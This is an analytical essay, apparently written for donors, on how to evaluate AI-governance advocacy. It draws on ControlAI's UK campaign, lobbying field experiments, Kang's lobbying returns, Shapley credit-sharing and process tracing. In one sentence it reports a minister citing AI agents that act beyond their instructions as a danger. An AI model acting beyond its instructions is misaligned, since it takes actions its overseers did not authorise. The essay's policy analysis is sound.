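The Commons never voted on the amendment. Sobel argued for it when MPs debated the bill on 16 June, but said, "I will not be pushing it to a vote", according to Hansard (2026), the official record. The minister replied that the bill already allowed the government to give orders to regulated companies when a threat to their systems endangered national security. The government could, for instance, make a company isolate an AI model and stop using it. Sobel asked for a meeting to discuss the matter further. MPs voted on three other amendments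 that day and rejected them all, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* reports.

A backbencher in the governing party can have good reasons to avoid a vote he expects to lose, since a friendly minister may be more useful to him than a recorded defeat. But without a vote, a donor doesn't learn how many signatories would defy their party's leaders over AI. The minister's reply also makes the amendment's value harder to judge, because it suggests the amendment might have changed the law less than the phrase "kill switch" implies.

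On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and pursue an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

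This letter is better evidence for ControlAI than the original 125 signatures because its signatories backed a specific ban that their own government might oppose. If most of them came from the 93 people at Westminster who had signed the earlier statement, roughly three-quarters of that group were willing to go much further. A donor could check this by comparing the two lists of names.

The government said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Its second reading was set for 13 November. Private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons notes, because Parliament has little time for them.

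In October ministers did act, but in a different direction. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and said the government would consider how the cyber security bill could better protect essential services. A week later the government tabled its own amendment to help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

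ControlAI's supporters can fairly point out that Sobel had asked for AI powers in the same bill four months earlier. Peers had also kept discussing the subject in the Lords, where they called for emergency powers including a kill switch, as *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September. But Narayan justified his plans by citing deepfake fraud, cyberattacks and AI agents that act beyond their instructions, and those dangers could have led the government to act without any amendment from Sobel.

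### Backbenchers and ministers

ControlAI has spent most of its effort on politicians who aren't ministers. In a study of official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza found at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies. ControlAI had about one. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which led on AI policy, industry had 314 meetings and ControlAI had none. Google and its AI division DeepMind alone met that department's ministers 37 times, more than all non-industry groups combined.

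Starting with backbenchers makes sense for a small group because they are easier to meet, and enough of them together can make a minister pay attention. But ministers control most of Parliament's time and write most of its laws, so the campaign eventually has to reach them. Access to ministers can also end quickly. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, but by July Burnham's new administration was answering questions about disbanding the science department (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Supporters in Parliament are more durable, at least until the next election. The Conservative Environment Network's group of more than 130 MPs shrank to 49 after the 2024 election.

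The study warns that industry's meetings don't by themselves prove undue influence, because meeting interested parties is part of a minister's job. Likewise, ControlAI's 160 meetings don't by themselves prove that it influenced policy. A donor who assumes that industry's meetings change policy but doubts that advocates' meetings do, or the reverse, is applying different standards to the same kind of evidence.

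### Putting a price on attention

Groups that try to persuade the public need even more steps to get from output to law. By January 2026, ControlAI had worked on 14 videos with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers in total. The subscriber total is the largest audience the creators might have reached, because some subscribers may never have watched the videos.

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to measure attention more carefully in *How Cost-Effective Are AI Safety YouTubers?* (2025). They estimated how many minutes people spent watching each creator's AI safety videos and divided by the cost. They then weighted the result by how valuable the audience is, how faithfully the video conveys its message, and how closely that message matches what Abramovitch and Chen think people most need to hear. They found large differences between channels.

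Watching time is a better starting point than subscribers or views, because a view can last a few seconds. However, the weights given to different channels' viewer-minutes are judgements, and they can decide the ranking. For example, if a popular channel gets 100 viewer-minutes per dollar and a policy podcast gets 20, the podcast ranks higher only if its minutes are weighted more than five times as heavily.

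| | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Audience | Fidelity | Message | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular channel | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Podcast, if its listeners count four times as much | 20 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 65 |
| Podcast, if its listeners count twice as much | 20 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 32 |

Nobody has good evidence on whether a congressional aide's attention is worth two, four or a thousand times as much as an average viewer's. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing two channels with similar audiences, because any error in that weight affects both equally.

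The measure also gives every minute of viewing the same weight. One person watching for an hour counts the same as sixty people watching for a minute each, although the hour might change someone's career and the sixty might soon forget what they saw. Minutes from viewers who already agreed with the video count as much as minutes from viewers whose minds it changed. A channel's average may depend on one video that happened to spread widely, in which case it is a poor guide to what the next donation would buy.

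ControlAI's advertising plans call for two billion views for $16 million, or 125 views per dollar. If each view lasted ten seconds, that would be about 21 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weighting. The total would be about the same whether 125 people saw an advertisement once or 12 people saw it about ten times each, but by ControlAI's estimate of how often people need to see an advertisement to remember it, only the 12 would remember it. Surveying people before and after they watch would give a donor better information, especially if the survey included similar people who hadn't watched.

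### When the count becomes the target

Counts become less informative once staff are told to raise them. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed it in monetary policy. At first, signatures may be a good sign of persuasion because only persuaded lawmakers bother to sign. If an adviser's job then depends on signatures, the adviser has reason to seek out the easiest lawmakers, soften the statement, or move on as soon as someone has signed. These tactics raise the total but make each signature weaker evidence of persuasion.

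Suppose an adviser has a month to either give twenty introductory briefings, which would produce about ten new signatures, or give eight, which would produce about four, and help an existing supporter secure a debate. An adviser whose manager counts only signatures will choose the twenty briefings, even if the debate would matter more.

Many of the 125 lawmakers in ControlAI's total have limited power over a ban, since a quarter sit in devolved legislatures and about half of the rest are peers. A group seeking a high count would probably end up with this mix, but so would one that contacts everybody, as ControlAI says it does. Peers have also been useful, as the Lords debates show.

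The funnel partly addresses Goodhart's problem. Because ControlAI also counts public statements and parliamentary actions, an adviser who collected worthless signatures would have few results to report at the later stages. Miotti stresses that ControlAI asks lawmakers to act "systematically and repeatedly", and he set a test for the group by calling 2026 the year to turn its UK momentum into "concrete policy change". ControlAI also argues that support is valuable in itself. In a reply to a reader of Miotti's post, it said it aims to build common knowledge, so that people who worry about extinction know that others do too. A lawmaker who sees a hundred colleagues on a list may feel safer adding her name, even if some of them signed without much thought.

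The later stages can become targets as well. ControlAI drafted Sobel's September bill, and a supportive MP introduced it through a procedure that seldom produces laws. A group could repeat that every year and report a growing list of parliamentary actions. Votes by uncommitted MPs and concessions from ministers are much harder for a group to arrange. Between such events, a donor could ask an outsider to interview a random sample of signatories a year after they signed. Signatories who can explain the risk in their own words and name something they have done about it help the campaign more than additional signatures would.

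## Does lobbying change what legislators do?

Legislators who meet a group's lobbyists often go on to vote the way the group wants. That is weak evidence that the meetings changed their votes, because lobbyists tend to seek out legislators who already agree with them.

Comparing the votes of legislators who met a lobbyist with the votes of those who didn't can mislead, because lobbyists choose whom to meet. In an invented example, a legislature has 50 members who like a bill and 50 who don't. Without lobbying, 80% of the first group and 20% of the second would vote for it. One lobbyist meets 40 members who like the bill and 10 who don't, and changes nobody's mind. She still appears effective, because 68% of the members she met vote for the bill, compared with 32% of the others. If a different lobbyist instead meets 10 members who like the bill and 40 who don't, and each meeting raises the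 chance of a yes vote by 20 percentage points, 52% of the members he met vote for it, compared with 68% of the others. He appears to have reduced support for the bill, although he increased it.

Kalla and Broockman (2016) explain in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that research on campaign money has the same problem. Giving to allies makes money look more powerful than it is, while giving to waverers can hide a real effect. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. The cleanest solution is to choose at random which legislators a group contacts, and a few advocacy groups have let political scientists do this during real campaigns.

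### Emails and phone calls from constituents

In an experiment published in 2009, Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly divided 120 of the state's 424 legislators into two groups, and the coalition asked supporters to email only one group, according to Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*. Bergan (2023) reports in *Ask the expert* that the emails raised support by an estimated 20 percentage points on two important votes.

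That is a large effect for about three emails per legislator, though each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails may be more than most bills attract. The estimate is very uncertain. If the two groups were the same size, a simple comparison of their votes would have a standard error, the typical error due to chance, of up to 9 points. The true effect usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, which here means between 2 and 38 points. Small experiments with striking results also tend to overestimate the true effect.

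A second experiment, in Michigan in 2011, found a smaller but still large effect. Bergan and Richard Cole worked with a coalition campaigning for a bill to make schools adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill, and connected those who agreed to their legislator's office. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or about 22, 33 or 65 calls. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, according to Bergan (2015).

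In the experiment, 65 calls to a legislator worked no better than 22, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from so few constituents that a handful of calls is enough. If so, a group that reports thousands of messages may have achieved most of its effect with the first few to each office.

Winning extra votes changes whether a bill passes only when the count is close. Twelve more votes will pass a bill heading for 45 out of 100, but one heading for 30 would still fail, and one heading for 70 would pass without them.

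*Writing Your Representatives*, an online post about whether contacting lawmakers is worthwhile, uses the two experiments to estimate the cost of changing an outcome. It multiplies a cautious estimate of how much each message shifts votes by the number of legislators and by how often a shift of a given size would have reversed past votes. For Congress, it scales up the number of messages in line with population, then doubles it because Congress gets more attention than a state legislature.

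| Legislature | Messages to change one outcome | Cost, mainly of people's time |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17,000 | $440,000 |
| California | Not given | $3.1 million |
| US Congress | 2.2 million | $58 million |

These are median estimates, and the 90% range for Congress runs from $4 million to $500 million. The writer thinks $58 million would probably be worth paying for a federal version of California's SB 53. If the roughly 5,000 calls and emails that PauseAI US counts had all concerned the same federal bill, they would have had about a 0.2% chance of changing one outcome in Congress under this model.

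The model is more convincing for states than for Congress. Members of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, and nobody has tested whether a few more messages change their votes. The model also gives every message the same effect, which doesn't fit the Michigan result.

### Who gets a meeting

Kalla and Broockman's own experiment tested whether political donors get more access to Congress. In 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, wanted members of the House to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed 191 House offices, asking each to meet about a dozen CREDO members who lived nearby. All had given money to political campaigns, but CREDO mentioned this to only 64 randomly chosen offices. It described the visitors to the other 127 simply as constituents.

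Eight of the 64 offices that were told about donations offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of the 127 that weren't. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred times, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only eleven such meetings. Mentioning donations made little difference to whether an office agreed to any meeting, with 48% agreeing when told and 43% when not.

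These figures show why a donor who sees that a group has met 100 congressional offices should ask whom it met. A polite email from constituents was enough to get a meeting at more than two in five offices, but only about one in eight of those meetings was with a senior person. Most were with legislative assistants or district directors, who work on policy but are less senior. Nearly three in ten were with other local staff, who rarely handle policy.

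The experiment provides little evidence about whether the meetings won support. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups. Several of their offices had never replied to the meeting request. If an advocacy group had met with those offices, it could easily have counted the cosponsorships as successes.

### What lobbyists' briefings changed

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports the most discouraging results for advocacy groups. It covers four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, one in the South and one in the North-east. Each lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators factual information about real bills, such as who would benefit and what the law already said. Camp and colleagues then checked whether those legislators publicly supported the bills.

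| Lobbyist and method | Sign of support | Without the information | With it | Estimated effect (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate, in person, 2016 | Cosponsoring veterans' bills | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 points (2.1) |
| College's lobbyist, by email, 2016 | Tweeting support for education funding | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 points (1.4) |
| Same lobbyist, by email and post, 2017 | Tweeting support for education funding | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 points (1.7) |
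| Head of a trade association, by email, 2018 | Tweeting support for student aid | 0% | 0% | 0 points (0) |

The experiment with the citizen advocate most closely resembles what AI-governance groups do. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew the legislature well. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and briefed each on four bills. The result makes an effect of more than about 3 points unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

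The legislators he set out to brief cosponsored 13 times, but at the control group's rate they would have done so about 16 times without him. Had there been no control group, he could have reported 22 briefings and 13 cosponsorships, and his work would have looked like a success. ControlAI's signing rate of nearly one in two among uncommitted politicians has no control group to compare it with. The campaign clearly produced signatures, since the politicians could hardly have signed a statement they had never seen, but nobody knows how much it changed what they do in Parliament.

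The other three experiments are weaker evidence. In two of them, the lobbyist also emailed the control group to ask for tweets, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding a page of research. Those two experiments produced only 21 tweets in total. In the third, nobody tweeted, perhaps because tweeting was the wrong thing to measure. A lobbyist may care much more about a private conversation with a committee chair.

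Camp and colleagues also had a member of the legislature's staff give the same veterans' briefings to other legislators. Those legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the time, ten percentage points more than the control group. But the staffer happened to brief people on more popular bills. Adjusting for this reduces the effect to 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could be due to chance. An earlier experiment with the same staffer found an increase of about 5 points, which makes a real effect more likely. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a neutral colleague more than an advocate. This is plausible, but their data don't firmly establish it.

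Two other experiments suggest that the effect of lobbying depends on who does it and where. In one, a phone call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbyists changed legislators' public positions when they took the legislators' staff to dinner, but not when they met the staff in the capitol building.

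All of this research leaves out much of what lobbyists do, such as helping to write a bill, persuading a committee chair to take it up, or spending years earning a legislator's trust. The lobbyists in Camp and colleagues' study arrived after the bills were largely finished and contacted each legislator only once or a few times. The Center for AI Policy's best evidence of influence was three edits to draft bills, which none of these experiments would have detected.

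A trial of community organising, covering 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, gives some evidence about longer efforts. Magee describes how organisers worked for two and a half years to make it harder for young people to buy alcohol, holding 1,518 one-to-one meetings and recruiting 2,415 residents. The trial found changes in the practices of police, shops and event organisers. Sustained organising can evidently change local institutions, but a town's alcohol sellers are much easier to reach than a national government.

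### When politicians acted on information

ControlAI believes that ignorance is the main obstacle to a ban on superintelligence. The best evidence that informing politicians can change policy comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities that was holding a convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research into letters reminding people to pay their taxes. In earlier trials, such letters had increased the number who paid.

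About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Hjort and colleagues phoned officials in the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and asked whether they were using reminders. Attending raised the chance that a municipality used them by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7%. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or as high as 21 points. Averaged over all invited mayors, the effect was about 4 points, or one extra municipality using reminders for every 25 invitations.

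Hjort and colleagues ran another experiment with 764 officials, mostly mayors, about programmes for young children. On average, the officials would give up roughly $36 worth of lottery tickets to learn a study's results. Seeing the results changed their beliefs on average, more so if the study was large, but about a quarter of the officials didn't change their beliefs at all.

Information had several advantages in Brazil that may explain why it worked there when it seemed to fail in the American legislatures. The mayors could adopt the policy themselves, without winning a vote. Reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, and hardly anyone objects to them. An organisation the mayors already trusted had invited them, and those who attended had chosen to hear about tax revenue. Most of these advantages disappear when an advocate asks a backbencher to support a costly ban. Hjort and colleagues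 also can't rule out that a recommendation alone would have worked as well as the research did.

### Who wins in Washington

Experiments test one contact at a time, but a law usually follows years of lobbying by several sides. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors chose 98 policy issues at random from those lobbyists said they were working on, and followed them for four years. *Writing Your Representatives* notes that neither lobbying budgets nor donations from political action committees predicted who would succeed.

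Money may still matter. Baumgartner and his co-authors suggest that spending on opposite sides may cancel out, and that rich and poor groups often belong to the same alliance. They also stress the strength of the status quo. A group that wants a new law has to get it past committees, both chambers and the president, while its opponents need to block it at only one of these stages. Existing policy already reflects the influence of powerful groups, so their money may mainly help to keep that policy in place.

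Changing energy policy is hard. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, traced 538 energy proposals through the Congress of 2007–2008. She followed each proposal separately because Congress often moves one from a failed bill into a successful one, as it did with a solar tax credit that became law in the bank bailout. Even so, 72% of the proposals never got out of committee and only 8.4% became law.

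Defenders of the status quo may also lobby more effectively. A study of the 2009 US climate bill found that lobbying by firms that expected to lose from it was significantly more effective than lobbying by firms that expected to gain, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

Changing policy is usually harder than defending it, which puts AI-governance groups that want new laws at a disadvantage. But these groups sometimes defend existing policy, as PauseAI US did when it organised letters against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. A donor can expect a group to do better at blocking such a measure than at passing an international treaty on the same budget.

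### Why a tiny effect can still pay

Kang estimates that lobbying changed the average energy proposal's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. The effect was small mainly because influence was expensive. Even with nobody else lobbying, a group would have had to spend at least $3 million to change a proposal's chance by 1.2 points. Opposing groups also cancelled out about a fifth of each other's direct effect.

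Lobbying was nevertheless profitable. Kang estimates that a proposal is worth more than $500 million on average to an interested group, and 1.2% of $500 million is $6 million. Spending $3 million therefore gains $6 million on average, although the lobbying will almost always appear to have achieved nothing. Kang's full model, which allows for competition between groups, gives an average return of 137% to 152%.

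Her figures also show that a leverage ratio can be very misleading. In an article summarising the research, Kang (2015) says that the proposals were worth more than $400 billion to major oil companies, which spent $160 million on lobbying, a ratio of 2,500 to one. But if lobbying changed each proposal's chance of passing by the average 0.05 percentage points, the gain was about $200 million, or $1.25 for each dollar spent.

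Advocacy groups' claims have the same structure, but the stakes are much larger because a donor can count the benefit to everyone, while a company counts only its own profits. The table shows the value of a dollar at Kang's price and at a price a hundred times higher.

| Value of the policy | Value per dollar if $3 million buys 1.2 points | Value per dollar if $3 million buys 0.012 points |
|---|---|---|
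| $100 million | $0.40 | $0.004 |
| $500 million | $2 | $0.02 |
| $10 billion | $40 | $0.40 |
| $1 trillion | $4,000 | $40 |

Whether lobbying makes sense for the energy company in the second row depends on the size of the effect. To a donor who values a law at $1 trillion, lobbying looks worthwhile at either price, so the calculation will hardly ever give them a reason to stop, even if the group is achieving nothing.

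Kang studied hundreds of proposals, so her evidence is better than an advocacy group's guess, but it depends heavily on a model. Lobbying reports give a company's total spending but don't divide it among proposals, so Kang assumed that companies keep spending until another dollar would bring in only a dollar of benefit. Assuming that companies lobby sensibly makes a finding that lobbying is profitable more likely. She also left out environmental groups and didn't measure how lobbying affects which proposals Congress considers.

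Kang's price is still a useful check on claims about AI policy. It is at least $2.5 million per percentage point, in 2007–2008 dollars. ControlAI expects to pay about $5 million per point for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. It would be surprising if the ban cost only twice as much per point as an energy provision in one country, especially since most energy lobbyists worked for established companies and trade associations. ControlAI argues that its campaign will face unusually little opposition, but that can't explain the low price, because Kang's figure is already the price when nobody else is lobbying.

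### How far the results apply to AI

Legislators who know little about a subject should be easier to influence. Bergan thinks this partly explains his Michigan result, because the press gave bullying little coverage and the parties hadn't taken clear positions. He expects smaller effects on issues that are better known and more divisive. Many state legislators know similarly little about AI audits or incident reporting. A state bill with a vote approaching, and constituents willing to phone about it, is probably the closest match in AI policy to the experiments that found large effects.

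AI is becoming less like that, however. A super PAC that opposes AI regulation spent $8.2 million against one congressional candidate in 2026, and legislators who saw this know that their position on AI could hurt them in an election. Many of them may still be unfamiliar with the idea of superintelligence, but as soon as an advocate proposes a ban, they will hear from companies and colleagues who oppose it. A first briefing could therefore have a large effect that fades before a vote.

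Camp and colleagues point to a standard theory of lobbying, which predicts that lobbyists have little influence when legislators see their goals as extreme, because legislators can't tell honest information from exaggeration. Other theories predict more influence if legislators can check what a lobbyist tells them or expect to deal with the lobbyist again. A group that warns of extinction has to rely on forecasts, while one that promotes incident reporting can point to past incidents. The group warning of extinction therefore has more to gain from respected scientists who will confirm that the risk is serious, and from staying in touch with legislators for years.

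People who disagree with a message may also dismiss the person delivering it. In a survey experiment that Bergan describes, local officials rated an imaginary constituent as less well informed if the constituent disagreed with them about the minimum wage. They thought the constituent understood the issue better if the letter cited a study. Many legislators have no firm view on superintelligence yet, so advocates may face less of this resistance now than they will after the parties take sides. This is a reason to brief legislators early, although the evidence comes from an experiment that used imaginary letters.

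It seems reasonable for donors to start by assuming that a typical briefing on a bill someone else has written has an effect of a few percentage points at most. They can justify a higher figure for phone calls from constituents to state legislators. They have much less evidence about drafting bills, building long relationships or persuading a government to take up a new issue, which is where advocates believe they do their best work. The experiments neither support nor contradict this belief.

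Advocacy groups could produce better evidence by running experiments. When ControlAI starts work in a new country, it could contact a random half of the legislators first and the rest six months later. Before contacting the second half, it could count how many legislators in each half had raised superintelligence in parliament. That would be a better measure than signatures on ControlAI's own statement, because legislators who haven't heard of the statement can't sign it. In a parliament of 600, if 5% of the uncontacted legislators raised the subject, the experiment would probably detect an increase to about 11% among those contacted. Legislators talk to each other, so some of the effect would spread to the second half and make the campaign look less effective than it was. The delay would barely slow the campaign, because a small team can't brief 600 people at once.

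## Who gets credit when a law passes?

A donor who is sure that lobbying helped pass a law still has to decide which groups deserve credit. Each group involved can honestly argue that the bill needed its help. Politicians also have their own reasons for acting, and a lot depends on luck.

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt use two US campaigns to illustrate the role of luck. Supporters of health-care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars over decades on research, coalitions and grassroots organising, and Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Supporters of a cap on carbon emissions ran a similar campaign for more than ten years, with help from rich environmental groups, large businesses and an Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference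 may have been mainly "dumb luck".

In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles later compared politics to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and a spin every day. Advocates can load the gun, but they can't choose the day it fires. Taken literally, his numbers imply that a perfectly prepared group has about a one-in-six chance of success in ten years.

### Three groups and one bill

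Suppose groups A, B and C all lobby for a bill that any two of them could get passed, and it passes. Without A, the other two would still have succeeded, so A made no difference. The same is true of B and C, so by this test no group gets credit. But A can also say that it and B were enough to pass the bill, and that B would have failed alone. B and C can make the same kind of claim. If the law is worth $10 billion, the three groups could claim a total of $30 billion in their annual reports.

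The Shapley value divides credit among the groups that campaigned for a law so that their shares add up to one law. For each order in which the groups could have joined the campaign one at a time, the method gives all the credit to the group whose arrival secures the bill. Each group's share is its average credit across all the orders.

| Order of joining | Group that secures the bill |
|---|---|
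| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

Each group secures the bill in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit. The shares are equal only because the groups are interchangeable. If the bill needed A plus either of the others, perhaps because a committee chair trusted only A, A would get two-thirds and the others a sixth each.

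Politicians deserve credit too. Suppose the bill needs any two of the three groups, a particular legislator to promote it, and a governor to sign it. The legislator and the governor then get 35% of the credit each, and each group's share drops from a third to a tenth. A group that divides the credit only among advocates can therefore greatly overstate its own share.

Shapley shares help a donor compare track records without counting the same law three times, but they don't show where the next dollar should go. If all three groups already have enough money, another gift to any of them won't affect the bill. If only A has money, funding B will get the bill passed. B's Shapley share is a third in both cases.

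### How Friends of the Earth won a climate law

One example is The Big Ask, Friends of the Earth's campaign for the UK's Climate Change Act of 2008, which can now be judged with years of hindsight. In *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, Carter and Childs reconstruct the campaign from documents and interviews with campaigners, politicians and officials. Childs was on the campaign team and still worked for Friends of the Earth, so he had a stake in how much credit the campaign received.

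Two of the group's campaigners, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, came up with the idea in late 2004. They wanted the law to limit the country's total emissions over all the years leading up to a distant target, so that governments couldn't put off the cuts. WWF and the RSPB, a bird charity, decided to wait and see, and Greenpeace initially rejected the idea.

Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, said in 2005 that no new climate law was necessary. Friends of the Earth then put most of its campaigning resources into changing MPs' minds. Its supporters sent postcards to their MPs, and about 200 postcards seemed to be enough to get an MP to sign a motion calling for the law. On 1 September 2006 David Cameron, the Conservative leader, joined the group's director in calling for a climate bill. Within six weeks Beckett's successor, David Miliband, promised legislation.

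There were other reasons for the government to act. The scientific evidence was getting stronger, and the press was paying more attention. Cameron had made the environment central to his effort to improve his party's image. Gordon Brown, who hoped to become prime minister, responded by inviting environmental groups to Downing Street and encouraging them to mobilise the public. Miliband was ambitious too. Carter and Childs call the Big Ask "only one factor" but consider its influence profound.

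The Stern report, which warned of the economic damage from climate change, came out on 30 October 2006. Its publication can't explain a promise Miliband had made more than two weeks earlier, though it may have strengthened the government's resolve.

The Act's contents also suggest who deserves credit. It set legally binding five-year carbon budgets, which resemble Worthington's original idea, and Miliband had recruited her to help draft the bill. But the government refused the binding annual targets that Friends of the Earth wanted. The Act also created an independent committee on climate change, which Cameron had added in his own model bill. A donor could reasonably give Friends of the Earth much of the credit for the carbon budgets and less for the committee.

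Friends of the Earth groups later tried to repeat the campaign in seven other European countries. In Hungary, more than 400 civil-society groups supported a draft bill, but the government withdrew it shortly before the 2010 election. Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Sweden passed climate laws of varying strength between 2011 and 2017. These cases suggest that the campaign's success depended heavily on British politics. They also suggest that Britain might have passed some kind of climate law within a decade without the campaign, although the British Act may have encouraged the later laws.

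### Weighing the evidence

Process tracing is a method for working out what caused a single event. In *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, Bennett compares it to detective work. An investigator lists the possible explanations, works out what to expect at every stage if each were true, and looks for evidence that fits one much better than the others.

Some evidence is useful mainly for ruling explanations out. If a group says it wrote an amendment, its draft must be older than the legislator's. Failing this "hoop test" disproves the claim, but passing it adds little support. Other evidence, called a "smoking gun", strongly supports the claim, such as an email in which the legislator's aide asks to use the group's wording. The absence of such an email means little because aides often make these requests by phone.

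As with counts of signatures, what matters is how much likelier the evidence is if the group had an effect:

> new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the group mattered ÷ chance of the evidence if it didn't)

Suppose a donor starts out thinking there is a 30% chance (odds of 3 to 7) that the British government would not have promised a climate bill in 2006 without the Big Ask. The donor then considers four facts from Carter and Childs's history, using probabilities invented for this example.

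| Evidence | Chance if the Big Ask was necessary | Chance if it wasn't | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers rejected the idea in 2005 and accepted it in 2006 | 90% | 45% | 2 | 46% |
| Miliband asked his adviser for a brief on Friends of the Earth's proposal | 60% | 15% | 4 | 77% |
| Miliband publicly acknowledged the group's role | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 82% |
| Cameron had his own reasons to promote green policies | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 70% |

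The first fact doubles the odds to 6 to 7, or 46%. The request for a brief is the strongest evidence because Miliband would have had less reason to study this particular proposal if he had been planning a law anyway. His public thanks are weak evidence because ministers often thank campaigners out of politeness. Cameron's motives lower the estimate because they could have led to a climate bill without the campaign.

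The final 70% is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. The same evidence would move a donor who started at 10% to 37%, and one who started at 50% to 84%. Fairfield and Charman, in *Formal Bayesian process tracing*, warn that putting numbers on this kind of evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". The numbers are still useful for finding out why two people disagree. If one thinks ministers routinely request briefs on campaigners' ideas, the two can ask a former adviser whether that is true.

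Miliband's adviser later confirmed privately that Friends of the Earth had played a large role. Multiplying the odds again for his statement would be a mistake, because he and Miliband saw the same events from the same office. An account from someone on the opposing side would add more evidence.

Even if the Big Ask was necessary, it wasn't solely responsible. The bill may have needed Cameron and Miliband just as much.

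### Who passed California's SB 53?

Contribution analysis is a less mathematical method. John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's national auditor, summarised it in 2008 in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a guide for people who run agricultural research programmes. It has six steps, which a donor could apply to Encode's claim that SB 53, California's AI transparency law, is one of its wins:

1. Define the question. Asking whether Encode made a difference is more realistic than asking what percentage of the law it caused. The donor should also consider whether a group of ten people could plausibly have had the effect it claims.
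2. Write down how the work should have led to the law, including the assumption behind each link. For instance, Encode helps shape the bill, its coalition wins over legislators, and the governor signs.
3. Gather existing evidence about each link and about other possible causes.
4. Put the story together and find its weakest link.
5. Look for new evidence about that link.
6. Revise the story, and repeat the process if it is still unconvincing.

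The evidence for the first link, Encode's involvement in SB 53, is strong. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, named three outside sponsors: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In California, a bill's sponsors are groups that help develop and promote it.

The sponsors' claim to credit is weakest for the governor's signature. Encode had also co-sponsored SB 1047, which Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier AI. In their June 2025 report, they favoured transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener then expanded SB 53 to reflect their advice. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September. Because the bill followed his own experts' advice and had the support of a leading AI company, Newsom might have signed it whatever the sponsors did.

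But he could only sign a bill that someone had written and steered through the legislature. A donor could test Encode's claim by comparing successive drafts of the bill with Encode's suggestions, or by asking the governor's former staff whether they had planned a bill of their own. The evidence so far supports the claim that Encode helped produce SB 53, but there is much less support for the claim that California would have no such law without it.

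The veto also makes it harder to divide the credit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53. If SB 1047 led Newsom to consult the academics, as seems likely, the fund helped bring about a law it didn't sponsor, and a list of the bills it sponsored that passed would omit that contribution.

Mayne distinguishes three levels of rigour. At the simplest, an evaluator checks that a programme delivered its outputs and relies on a well-supported theory to link those outputs to results. This works for vaccinations, which earlier research shows produce immunity, but not for briefings, because no comparable research shows that they produce laws. The next level requires evidence that the programme changed the behaviour of people it dealt with directly, such as Wiener's staff. At the most demanding level, the evaluator examines later effects, such as whether SB 53 made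 AI companies safer.

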